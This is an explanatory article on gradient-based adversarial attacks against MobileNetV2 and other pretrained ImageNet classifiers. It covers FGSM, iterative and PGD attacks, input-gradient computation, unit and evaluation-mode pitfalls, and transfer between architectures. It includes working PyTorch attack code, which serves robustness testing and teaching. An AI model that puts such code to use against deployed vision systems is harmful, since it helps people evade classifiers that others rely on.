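# Gradient-based attacks on MobileNetV2 and other pretrained ImageNet classifiers, and how well they transfer between architectures

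## Adversarial images, full access and MobileNetV2

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, which use layers of weighted sums to turn pixel values into a score for each category. The weights are learned from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. A person usually sees the same object in both images.

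Anyone who has a network's weights can compute such a perturbation with the same calculus used to train the network. The altered image often misleads other networks too, including ones of a different design. Researchers call this transfer. They often use MobileNetV2, a small network that Google researchers designed for phones, in experiments on both the attacks and their transfer.

### What an ImageNet classifier computes

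ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs, and its annual competition became the standard test of object recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) traces the competition's history from 2010. The classification task has 1,000 classes, such as "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard", and more than 1.2 million images, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). Accuracy figures normally come from a separate validation set of 50,000 images, which *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018) also used to compare processors. A pretrained ImageNet model is one whose weights somebody has already fitted to this data and published.

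In its usual form MobileNetV2 takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values (red, green, blue) for each, which makes 150,528 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales them before they reach the first layer. What comes out is a list of 1,000 raw class scores, the logits z(1) to z(1000). The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

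p(i) = exp z(i) / [exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(1000)]

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that label is correct.

Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights. For classifiers this is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the true class y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

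### Norms and the budget

"Slightly" needs a number. Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, a list of 150,528 changes, one for each colour value. Two measures of its size are in common use:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …)

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The budget ε is the maximum allowed L∞ norm, usually given in units of 1/255 of the full range, the spacing between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so a limit on it permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to all of them.

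Perturbation sizes under the L∞ and L2 norms are not interchangeable. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2, while an L2 limit of 5, spread evenly, allows only about 3.3/255 per value. Perturbation sizes also depend on the pixel scale. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks MobileNetV2 with ε values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15, but its pixels run from −1 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale these values are halved, to about 1.3/255, 12.8/255 and 19.1/255.

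Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the L∞ limit by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. The argument is sound for very small budgets, but much of the literature now uses larger ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark of transfer attacks, use 16/255 and call it common practice. At that size, the case for L∞ depends on how well it matches what people notice, and it is only a rough guide to that. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference a viewer would care about but produces a huge L∞ norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,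 adopted the L∞ limit as a natural one and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research.

### The attack as a maximization

With these pieces the untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong label, has a short statement:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ staying within the legal pixel range

Here f is the classifier. The images that satisfy the first condition form the ε-ball around x, which is a cube under L∞. For a targeted attack, which seeks a specific wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t and minimizes the loss instead.

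The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is a proxy for that. If the loss is below 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. If the loss is above 6.91, the true class has less than a thousandth of the probability, so some other class must have more and the label is wrong. Between those values the label can be right or wrong, so a tester has to check it directly. The tester also has to know whether the label was right before the attack, because MobileNetV2 gets more than a quarter of the unaltered validation images wrong, and counting those as successes would overstate how well the attack works.

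Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that makes the classifier output a chosen label. This gives a distance for each image, whereas limiting the perturbation to a given ε gives a success rate, which is easier to compare across models.

No practical method solves either problem exactly for a network of this size. An attack that succeeds proves the network has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because it searched badly. Mądry and colleagues make this point about attacks in general. They also use the maximization for defense, by training the network on the worst images the attack can find. The result is called an adversarially trained model, while a standard model is trained only on ordinary images.

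Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can suffice. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average weight has magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel. For weights of equal magnitude, the typical shift is then about εm√n, which is about 388 times smaller for 150,528 inputs. Real networks are not linear, so the figure is only an illustration, but experiments show the same contrast between chosen and random changes. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06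 on a 0-to-1 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the model's architecture, weights and gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, also requires knowledge of the training data in its general definition, and classes an attacker who has the weights but not the data as "gray-box". The weights are enough for the attacks discussed here, and the distinction makes little difference for a public model trained on a public dataset.

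In a query-based attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but can submit images and see its outputs. If the outputs include logits or confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change between queries. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between two classes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

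In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights they have, without querying the target model or using its gradients, and then tries the finished image on the target. Transfer attacks and query-based attacks can overlap, since some attackers first query the target to train a surrogate that resembles it.

The white-box setting gives the attacker more access than most real attackers would have, in order to test a system against the worst case. It doesn't show how often anyone mounts such attacks. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which 100 of 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain turned out to be adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, none of which required a gradient.

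### Early results

Adversarial examples predate deep learning. According to NIST, two teams demonstrated them in 2004 against the linear classifiers in spam filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, written in 2013 and posted in 2017) introduced gradients, using them to help malicious PDF files evade detection by support vector machines and neural networks.

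Szegedy and colleagues independently developed the gradient approach in the same year, coined the term "adversarial examples", and demonstrated them on deep image classifiers. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, to alter photographs that AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet network, had classified correctly, until it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If that is a root-mean-square change on the 0-to-1 scale, as elsewhere in the paper, it is less than 2/255.

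The same paper contains the first measurements of transfer between neural networks, made on small MNIST classifiers without convolutions. The team split the training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and crafted minimal perturbations against the first network. The resulting images fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9%. When the team enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. Transfer therefore depended heavily on both perturbation size and shared training data. Because the experiment used small networks and handwritten digits, its percentages are weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers.

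A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method, which made it quick to attack whole test sets. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labels a panda as a gibbon after pixel values change by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

### MobileNetV2

Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) designed MobileNetV2 for good accuracy within the memory and computing limits of a phone. The network is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, a stack of grids called channels.

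Most of the saving in computation comes from depthwise separable convolutions. A standard convolution with k×k filters combines neighbouring positions and all channels at once. On a grid of h×w positions, with d input channels and d′ output channels, it takes h·w·d·d′·k² multiply-adds. The separable version first applies one k×k filter to each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position with a 1×1 convolution, which takes h·w·d·(k² + d′) multiply-adds in total. With MobileNetV2's 3×3 filters, this reduces the number of multiply-adds by a factor of 8 to 9.

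The network arranges these operations in blocks. In each block, a 1×1 convolution expands the channels, usually sixfold (from 64 to 384, for example), a 3×3 depthwise convolution filters them, and another 1×1 convolution projects them down to a small number, the bottleneck. If a block's input and output have the same shape, a shortcut adds the input to the output. The blocks are called inverted residuals because their shortcuts connect narrow layers, whereas those in earlier residual networks connected wide ones. Sandler and colleagues report 19 blocks, but the rows of their layer table add up to 17, ten of which have matching input and output shapes. They included the shortcuts to help gradients pass through many layers during training. The shortcuts also help an attacker, who needs the gradient to reach the input pixels.

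The first two steps in a block are each followed by ReLU6, a function that replaces negative values with 0 and values above 6 with 6. Its slope is 1 between those limits and 0 outside them, so a unit whose input falls outside the range passes no gradient back. The projection has no such function after it, which makes the bottleneck linear. The designers found that a nonlinearity there destroyed information and reduced performance by several percent. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance, follows every layer. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. In the finished model they are stored constants, so the operation reduces to a fixed multiplication and addition. Nothing in this design prevents a gradient attack, because each step has a derivative almost everywhere and standard software computes it automatically.

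Sandler and colleagues reported 72.0% top-1 accuracy for MobileNetV2, with 3.4 million parameters, 300 million multiply-adds per image and a running time of 75 milliseconds on one core of a Google Pixel 1 phone. The figures for the downloadable weights differ slightly. The Keras software library lists 71.3% accuracy and 3.5 million parameters. PyTorch's *mobilenet_v2* page offers two sets of weights, with accuracies of 71.878% and 72.154%, each with 3,504,872 parameters in a 13.6-megabyte file. VGG16, an older network, also has 71.3% accuracy in the Keras table, but it has 138.4 million parameters.

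MobileNetV2 appears often in robustness tests partly because it is fast, although its advantage depends on the hardware. Keras lists 25.9 milliseconds per step on a CPU, against 58.2 for ResNet50, a common larger network, but on a GPU the gap shrinks to 3.8 against 4.6. Easy access and habit probably matter as much. The weights are public, the network was designed for mobile devices, and it is the first one many newcomers attack because TensorFlow's tutorial uses it. Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021), in *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*, ran six white-box attacks on it with 250 images and found that average accuracy fell from 70.07% to 4.63%. Wang and colleagues also include it among the target models of their benchmark.

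MobileNetV2 is an architecture with many sets of weights. TensorFlow alone provides ImageNet weights for 22 variants, which differ in input size and in the number of filters per layer. Full access means access to one particular set of weights. Someone who crafts a perturbation on the Keras weights and tries it on a phone app that runs the PyTorch weights is carrying out a transfer attack, even though the architecture is the same.

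## Computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels

An attacker with a particular set of MobileNetV2 weights needs the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 150,528 pixel values while the weights are held fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients during training, computes all of these rates with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Estimating them one at a time, by changing each value slightly and running the network again, would take more than three hours for one photograph at the 75 milliseconds per image that Sandler and colleagues measured on a phone.

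Backpropagation starts at the loss and moves towards the image one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's derivative as the chain rule requires. In training it can stop at the first layer's weights, because the pixels don't need adjusting. An attack goes one step further and computes the gradient with respect to the first layer's input, which is the pixels.

### A network small enough to work by hand

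Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, three hidden units with ReLU6, and two classes, of which the first is correct. The forward pass is:

a₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.0, so h₁ = 1.0

a₂ = −x₁ + x₂ = −0.4, so h₂ = 0

a₃ = 10x₁ + 5x₂ = 7.0, so h₃ = 6

z(1) = 2h₁ + h₂ = 2

z(2) = 0.5h₃ − 2h₁ = 1

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and the loss is 0.313.

The backward pass begins with a convenient fact about cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, and with respect to the true class's logit it is the probability minus one. Here these are 0.269 and −0.269. Each hidden unit then adds up what reaches it through its outgoing weights:

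∂L/∂h₁ = 2 × (−0.269) − 2 × 0.269 = −1.076

∂L/∂h₂ = 1 × (−0.269) = −0.269

∂L/∂h₃ = 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.134

Only a₁ lies between 0 and 6, so ReLU6 passes back only the first unit's gradient:

∂L/∂x₁ = 2 × (−1.076) = −2.152

∂L/∂x₂ = −1 × (−1.076) = 1.076

To raise the loss, the attacker should therefore lower x₁ and raise x₂. If both move by 0.01, the predicted rise from the gradient is 0.0323 and the true rise is 0.0337. If both move by 0.1, the logits become 1.4 and 1.6 and the label flips, but the predicted rise is 0.323 and the true rise is 0.485. The prediction is less accurate here because the gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes. The third unit contributes nothing to the gradient, but it would start to affect the loss if a₃ fell below 6.

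Training would use the same −1.076 to compute the gradient with respect to the weight that links x₁ to the first unit. The chain rule would then multiply −1.076 by the pixel value, 0.6, rather than by the weight, 2, as it does for the pixel.

### One MobileNetV2 block

A block of MobileNetV2 works the same way with bigger arrays. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv2* puts batch normalization directly after each of the three convolutions, and so ahead of ReLU6 in the first two steps. Write E, D and P for the expansion, depthwise and projection convolutions and S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the fixed multiplications that batch normalization performs in a finished model. A block with a shortcut turns its input u into

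v = u + S₃P · ReLU6(S₂D · ReLU6(S₁E u))

This leaves out the constants that batch normalization adds. They help decide which units fall between 0 and 6 but otherwise drop out of the derivative. If g is the gradient of the loss at the block's output, the gradient at its input is

g + Eᵀ S₁ M₁ Dᵀ S₂ M₂ Pᵀ S₃ g

The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose, which applies the same weights in the opposite direction. The masks M₁ and M₂ are 1 for every unit whose input was between 0 and 6 on the forward pass and 0 for every other unit.

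Suppose the gradient at one output value of the block is 0.2. The shortcut passes 0.2 unchanged to the corresponding input value. Along one route through the other branch, a scale of 1.5 and a projection weight of 0.4 turn the gradient into 0.12. If the depthwise unit's input was 3.1, the mask passes the gradient, and a scale of 2 and a filter weight of −0.5 make it −0.12. If the expanded unit's input was 2.4, the mask there also passes the gradient, and a scale of 1 and an expansion weight of 0.3 bring it to −0.036. The two contributions add up to 0.164. If the expanded unit's input had been 7.2, the mask would have blocked the gradient, and the route through this branch would have contributed nothing. The full gradient at the input value is the sum over all such routes.

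In the MobileNetV2 blocks that work on a 14-by-14 grid with 64 channels, the expansion produces 384 channels, so each ReLU6 mask has 75,264 entries. Sandler and colleagues counted the positive channels after each ReLU6 layer and found that about half were positive on average, both before and after training, though the count varied far more from place to place after training. Their count includes units above 6, which pass no gradient, so the share that pass one may be somewhat less than half.

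A path from the logits back to the pixels passes through 35 of these masks if it takes no shortcuts. The ten shortcuts bypass 20 of them, so the shortest path passes through 15. This is one reason the gradient still contains useful information when it reaches the image. Another is that average pooling, just before the final layer, divides the gradient equally among the 49 positions in its 7-by-7 grid, so every region of the image starts with some.

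### The TensorFlow tutorial, step by step

TensorFlow's tutorial computes this gradient for MobileNetV2 in a few lines of code. It loads the network with `weights='imagenet'` and `include_top=True`, which keeps the final layer that produces the 1,000 class scores. It then sets `trainable = False`. This isn't strictly needed for the input gradient, since the later code differentiates only with respect to the image, but in Keras it also stops batch normalization from switching to its training behaviour.

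The `preprocess` function converts the pixels to decimal numbers, resizes the photograph to 224 by 224, rescales the values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1, and adds a batch dimension, because the network expects a stack of images even when there is only one. The tutorial computes the gradient with respect to this resized array and never alters the photograph at its original size.

Next, the code encodes the label as a list of 1,000 numbers. The photograph shows a Labrador retriever, which is class 208 in the model's numbering, so the list has a 1 at index 208 and zeros everywhere else.

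`tf.GradientTape` records calculations so that TensorFlow can apply the chain rule backwards through them. By default, the tape follows only trainable variables. The image is an ordinary array, so the code calls `tape.watch(input_image)`; without that call, TensorFlow returns no gradient. While the tape is recording, the code runs the model and computes `CategoricalCrossentropy` between the label and the prediction. After recording ends, `tape.gradient(loss, input_image)` returns the gradient as an array of the same shape as the image.

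Finally, `tf.sign` replaces each entry with −1, 0 or 1, a step derived in the next section. The code multiplies the signs by ε, adds the result to the image and clips the sum to the valid range of −1 to 1. It computes the gradient only once and reuses the signs for every ε.

### The PyTorch equivalent

In PyTorch the image has to be marked as something to differentiate, and the rest follows the same order:

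```
model = mobilenet_v2(weights="IMAGENET1K_V2").eval()
x = image.clone().requires_grad_(True)
loss = cross_entropy(model((x - mean) / std), label)
gradient = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0]
direction = gradient.sign()
```

Here `image` holds pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, and the third line normalizes them inside the calculation, so the gradient is with respect to the unnormalized pixels. PyTorch's official tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), uses a small MNIST network and differentiates with respect to the normalized image instead. It reads the gradient from `data.grad`, converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the perturbation, clips to that range and normalizes again. Both methods give gradients with the same signs, because normalization divides by a positive number. The tutorial's code also skips images the network already misclassifies.

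Both libraries will return an array of plausible numbers even if the tester has made one of the mistakes described in the rest of this section.

### Inference mode

In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses stored means and variances, so its derivative is constant for each channel. In training mode, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so they also depend on the pixels and add terms to the derivative. For example, adding the same amount to every value in a channel doesn't change the normalized values in training mode, because the mean rises by that amount too. The training-mode gradient therefore differs from the gradient of the deployed model, and it also depends on the other images in the batch.

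Keras uses inference mode when code calls a model directly, as the tutorial does. A newly loaded PyTorch model starts in training mode, so both PyTorch versions above call `eval()`. The call also turns off dropout. In training mode, dropout sets a random fifth of the 1,280 features entering the PyTorch model's final layer to zero, so the gradient differs from run to run.

Forgetting `eval()` also changes the model under test, even though its trained weights stay the same, and this is easier to overlook. In training mode, every forward pass moves the stored averages a tenth of the way towards those of the current batch. After twenty passes, the original values count for only about 12% of the stored averages. Switching off gradients for the weights doesn't prevent this, and calling `eval()` afterwards doesn't undo it.

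### Logits, probabilities and vanishing gradients

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the gradients of the logits:

∇L = (p(y) − 1) ∇z(y) + the sum of p(i) ∇z(i) over all wrong classes i

When the model is nearly certain of the true class, p(y) is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. At p(y) = 0.99, each logit's gradient is multiplied by a factor of at most 0.01 in absolute value.

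A small gradient doesn't weaken an attack that uses only signs, but rounding can reduce the gradient to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a value within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ below 1 rounds to 1, so with one serious competing class, p(y) becomes exactly 1 when the true class leads by about 17 logits. The first term of the formula then becomes zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, often used for speed, this happens at a lead of about 8 logits, or a probability of roughly 99.98%. If the remaining terms also round to zero during backpropagation, the sign is 0 and the pixel doesn't change.

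Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published defense for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran 100 steps of a gradient attack with a budget of about 8/255, first on the published model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted labels. In the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Attacking the rescaled versions measured the model's weakness far more accurately.

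Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report results for what appears to be the same model. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and 79.12% under a 100-step attack with ordinary cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 40.12% when they divided the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiplied them by a factor chosen at each step to limit rounding error. About half of the correctly classified images had seemed robust only because the cross-entropy attack had almost no gradient to follow.

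That is an extreme case. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, at a budget of 4/255, the same rescaling lowered accuracy from 32.16% to 30.08% for a ResNet-50 and from 29.30% to 25.72% for a ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues also attribute these drops to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling changes how much weight the loss gives to each rival class, which would alter the attack even without rounding errors. They also tested a loss that subtracts the true class's logit from its strongest rival's, which has no exponentials to underflow. On the CIFAR-10 model it did as well as rescaling (40.07%), but on the ResNet-50 it was no better than cross-entropy (32.24%). Rounding therefore looks like a good explanation for the collapse on CIFAR-10, but it is doubtful that it explains the smaller drops on ImageNet.

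Software can cause the same loss of gradient earlier. Keras's MobileNetV2 returns probabilities by default, and the tutorial passes them to a loss function that expects probabilities. This is mathematically the same as starting from logits, but in an older version of TensorFlow's source code, in Android's repository, the two can produce different gradients. If TensorFlow has first compiled the calculation into a graph, the loss function uses the logits from before the softmax. If the code runs line by line, as the tutorial's does, the function clips the probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 before taking the logarithm. The margin is usually 10⁻⁷, and for any probability closer than that to 0 or 1, the clipped value is constant and the gradient is exactly zero. Keras has also had code that stores the logits alongside the softmax output for the loss to use, so the result can depend on the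 version.

A tester can remove the doubt by asking for logits. According to TensorFlow's reference page, setting `classifier_activation=None` returns them and works with the pretrained weights. The loss function then needs `from_logits=True`. PyTorch's MobileNetV2 already returns logits, which PyTorch's `cross_entropy` function expects.

The opposite mistake is to pass probabilities to a function that expects logits, which applies softmax twice. AWS's *Tensorflow redundant softmax* lists this as a code defect. With 1,000 classes, the loss then stays between about 5.91 and 6.91, whatever the model predicts. The direction of the gradient barely changes at first, because the extra softmax mostly multiplies it by p(y), so a single sign step may work normally and hide the error. But once an attack has pushed p(y) close to zero, the gradient shrinks again, whereas the correct loss would still give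 a large one.

None of these checks guarantees that a gradient is useful, and a later section describes tests for that.

### True label or predicted label

Computing the loss requires a label, which can be either the true class or the class the model predicts for the unaltered image. When the model classifies the image correctly, the two labels are the same, and so is the gradient. They differ for the more than a quarter of ImageNet validation images that MobileNetV2 misclassifies. Using the true label for these images moves them further from a class the model already wasn't predicting, while using the predicted label moves them away from a wrong class and may correct the prediction. Inkawhich avoids this choice by leaving misclassified images out.

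The choice of label does matter for some adversarially trained models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that models trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method were much more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones when the attack used the true label, an effect it calls label leaking. A one-step perturbation computed from the true label has a simple enough pattern that the model can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the perturbations did not depend on the true label, with accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on adversarial ones. The paper recommends using the model's most likely label instead of the true one.

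A standard MobileNetV2 is not trained on such perturbations, so it could not have learned to do this. In an attack with several steps, the tester should record the predicted label once, from the original image. If the label were recomputed at each step, the attack would start pushing the image away from the new class as soon as the prediction changed, which could undo the change.

### Pixel scales and the size of ε

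The most common silent error is probably confusing units. Keras's MobileNetV2 expects values from −1 to 1, so its preprocessing function divides each 8-bit value by 127.5 and subtracts 1. Multiplying an ε on that scale by 127.5 converts it to 8-bit steps. The tutorial's weakest attack, at about 1.3 steps, is close to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, and its strongest, at about 19.1, exceeds the 16 steps (16/255) common in transfer research.

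PyTorch's weights need a different conversion, which scales pixels to between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean from each channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue), and then divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of a perturbation, while subtracting the mean does not. A budget of 8/255 is 0.0314 on the 0-to-1 scale, which becomes 0.0314 / 0.229 = 0.137 in the normalized red channel.

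| Budget | 0-to-1 scale | Keras MobileNetV2 (−1 to 1) | PyTorch, red | PyTorch, green | PyTorch, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.0171 | 0.0175 | 0.0174 |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 0.0685 | 0.0700 | 0.0697 |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 | 0.1370 | 0.1401 | 0.1394 |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 0.1255 | 0.2740 | 0.2801 | 0.2789 |

Someone who adds 0.0314 (8/255) directly to PyTorch's normalized values will change each pixel by only about 1.8/255 while reporting a budget of 8/255, so the model will look much more robust than it is. Inkawhich's MNIST results suggest how large this error can be. The network's accuracy is 16.54% at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. MNIST's standard deviation is 0.3081, so applying an ε of 0.3 to normalized pixels would change them by only 0.092 on that scale. At ε = 0.1, which is slightly larger, accuracy is still 90.59%.

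The clipping bounds must be in the same units as the input. In PyTorch's normalized red channel, valid values run from about −2.12 to 2.25. Clipping them to the range 0 to 1 would, on the original 0-to-1 scale, raise every red value below 0.485 to 0.485 and lower every value above 0.714 to 0.714. This damages the image far more than the perturbation does, so the model may fail because of the clipping rather than the attack.

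Models in the same library can also take pixels on different scales. Keras's MobileNetV3 contains its own rescaling layer by default and takes pixels from 0 to 255, so an ε of 0.1 is 12.75 steps on that scale for MobileNetV2 but a tenth of a step for MobileNetV3. TensorFlow's reference page for the preprocessing function describes three conventions, which scale values to between −1 and 1, normalize each channel as PyTorch does, or reverse the order of the colour channels and centre the values without scaling them. The page also warns that the function may overwrite the array it receives. If a tester preprocesses that array again for MobileNetV2, every value ends up between about −1.008 and −0.992, and the network receives an almost completely black image.

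Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran into this problem when comparing 36 architectures in TensorFlow. They noted that for MobileNet, an ε of 1 applied after external preprocessing has the same effect as an ε of 128 (127.5, to be exact) applied to a model that does its preprocessing internally. They illustrated this by attacking a photograph of a hummingbird both ways. To fix the problem, they inserted a preprocessing layer into every model that lacked one, so that all the models accept 0-to-255 pixels and can share one ε and one clipping range. Backpropagation then accounts for the rescaling automatically, because it is a layer of the model like any other.

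## Choosing and running the attack

Once the gradient is correct and ε is in the right units, the attacker must choose how far to move the pixels and how often to recompute the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, so it requires the least computation of any attack. Most other attacks are based on it.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write g for the input gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

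L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Under an L∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximize each term separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation for the linear approximation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

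If the entries of g have an average magnitude of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, their magnitudes add up to about 150.5 over 150,528 values. With a budget of 8/255, the predicted rise in loss is then about 4.7. If the model gave the true class a probability of 90%, its loss would go from 0.1 to 4.8 and the probability would drop to about 0.8%.

FGSM changes a pixel with a tiny gradient as much as one with a large gradient, because the L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately, however many pixels change. Under an L2 limit, the same argument gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

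Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign formula is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, because its loss depends on the pixels only through one weighted sum. Their model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images after FGSM changed the pixels by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Where the linear estimate fails

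The predicted rise of 4.7 is calculated as if the gradient were constant out to the edge of the ε-ball. In MobileNetV2, the gradient changes along the way because changing the pixel values switches ReLU6 units on and off.

In the two-pixel network from the previous section, a larger FGSM step can raise the loss less than a smaller one. From (0.6, 0.2), where FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂, a single step of 0.3 raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.26, but a single step of 0.5 raises it only to 1.83, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. Partway along, the third hidden unit drops below 6 and the first drops below 0. After that, lowering x₁ reduces the loss.

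*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar result for Inception v3, a larger classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budgets tested, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32/255. It approached zero only near 128/255, where people can no longer recognize the images either. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an FGSM error rate on ImageNet of about 63–69% for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255.

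The evidence on how linear networks are is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along straight lines from original to adversarial images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since a line can cross many linear pieces whose slopes differ only a little. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were also very small, which favours a linear estimate.

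### Several smaller steps

An attacker can avoid much of the overshooting by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Kurakin and his co-authors called this the basic iterative method (BIM), and many later papers call it I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues compared single-step and iterative attacks on a standard ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. One full-size step fooled the model on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6%.

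Mądry and colleagues used a version with a random starting point, known as projected gradient descent (PGD). Because the attack raises the loss, it really performs ascent. The procedure is:

1. Start from the original image (I-FGSM), or add a random value between −ε and ε to each pixel value and clip to the legal range (PGD).
2. Compute the input gradient g at the current image.
3. Add α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
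4. Clip every value to within ε of the original image, and then to the legal range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

In PyTorch, with the same model and pixel scale as in the earlier example, this becomes:

```
noise = 2 * torch.rand_like(image) - 1
x_adv = (image + eps * noise).clamp(0, 1)
for _ in range(steps):
    x_adv.requires_grad_(True)
    loss = cross_entropy(model((x_adv - mean) / std), label)
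    g = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)[0]
    x_adv = x_adv.detach() + alpha * g.sign()
    x_adv = torch.max(torch.min(x_adv, image + eps), image - eps)
    x_adv = x_adv.clamp(0, 1)
```

The code becomes I-FGSM if it starts from `image.clone()`, and FGSM if it also takes only one step, with `alpha = eps`. Some papers use the name PGD for an attack without a random start, so a tester should state the starting point.

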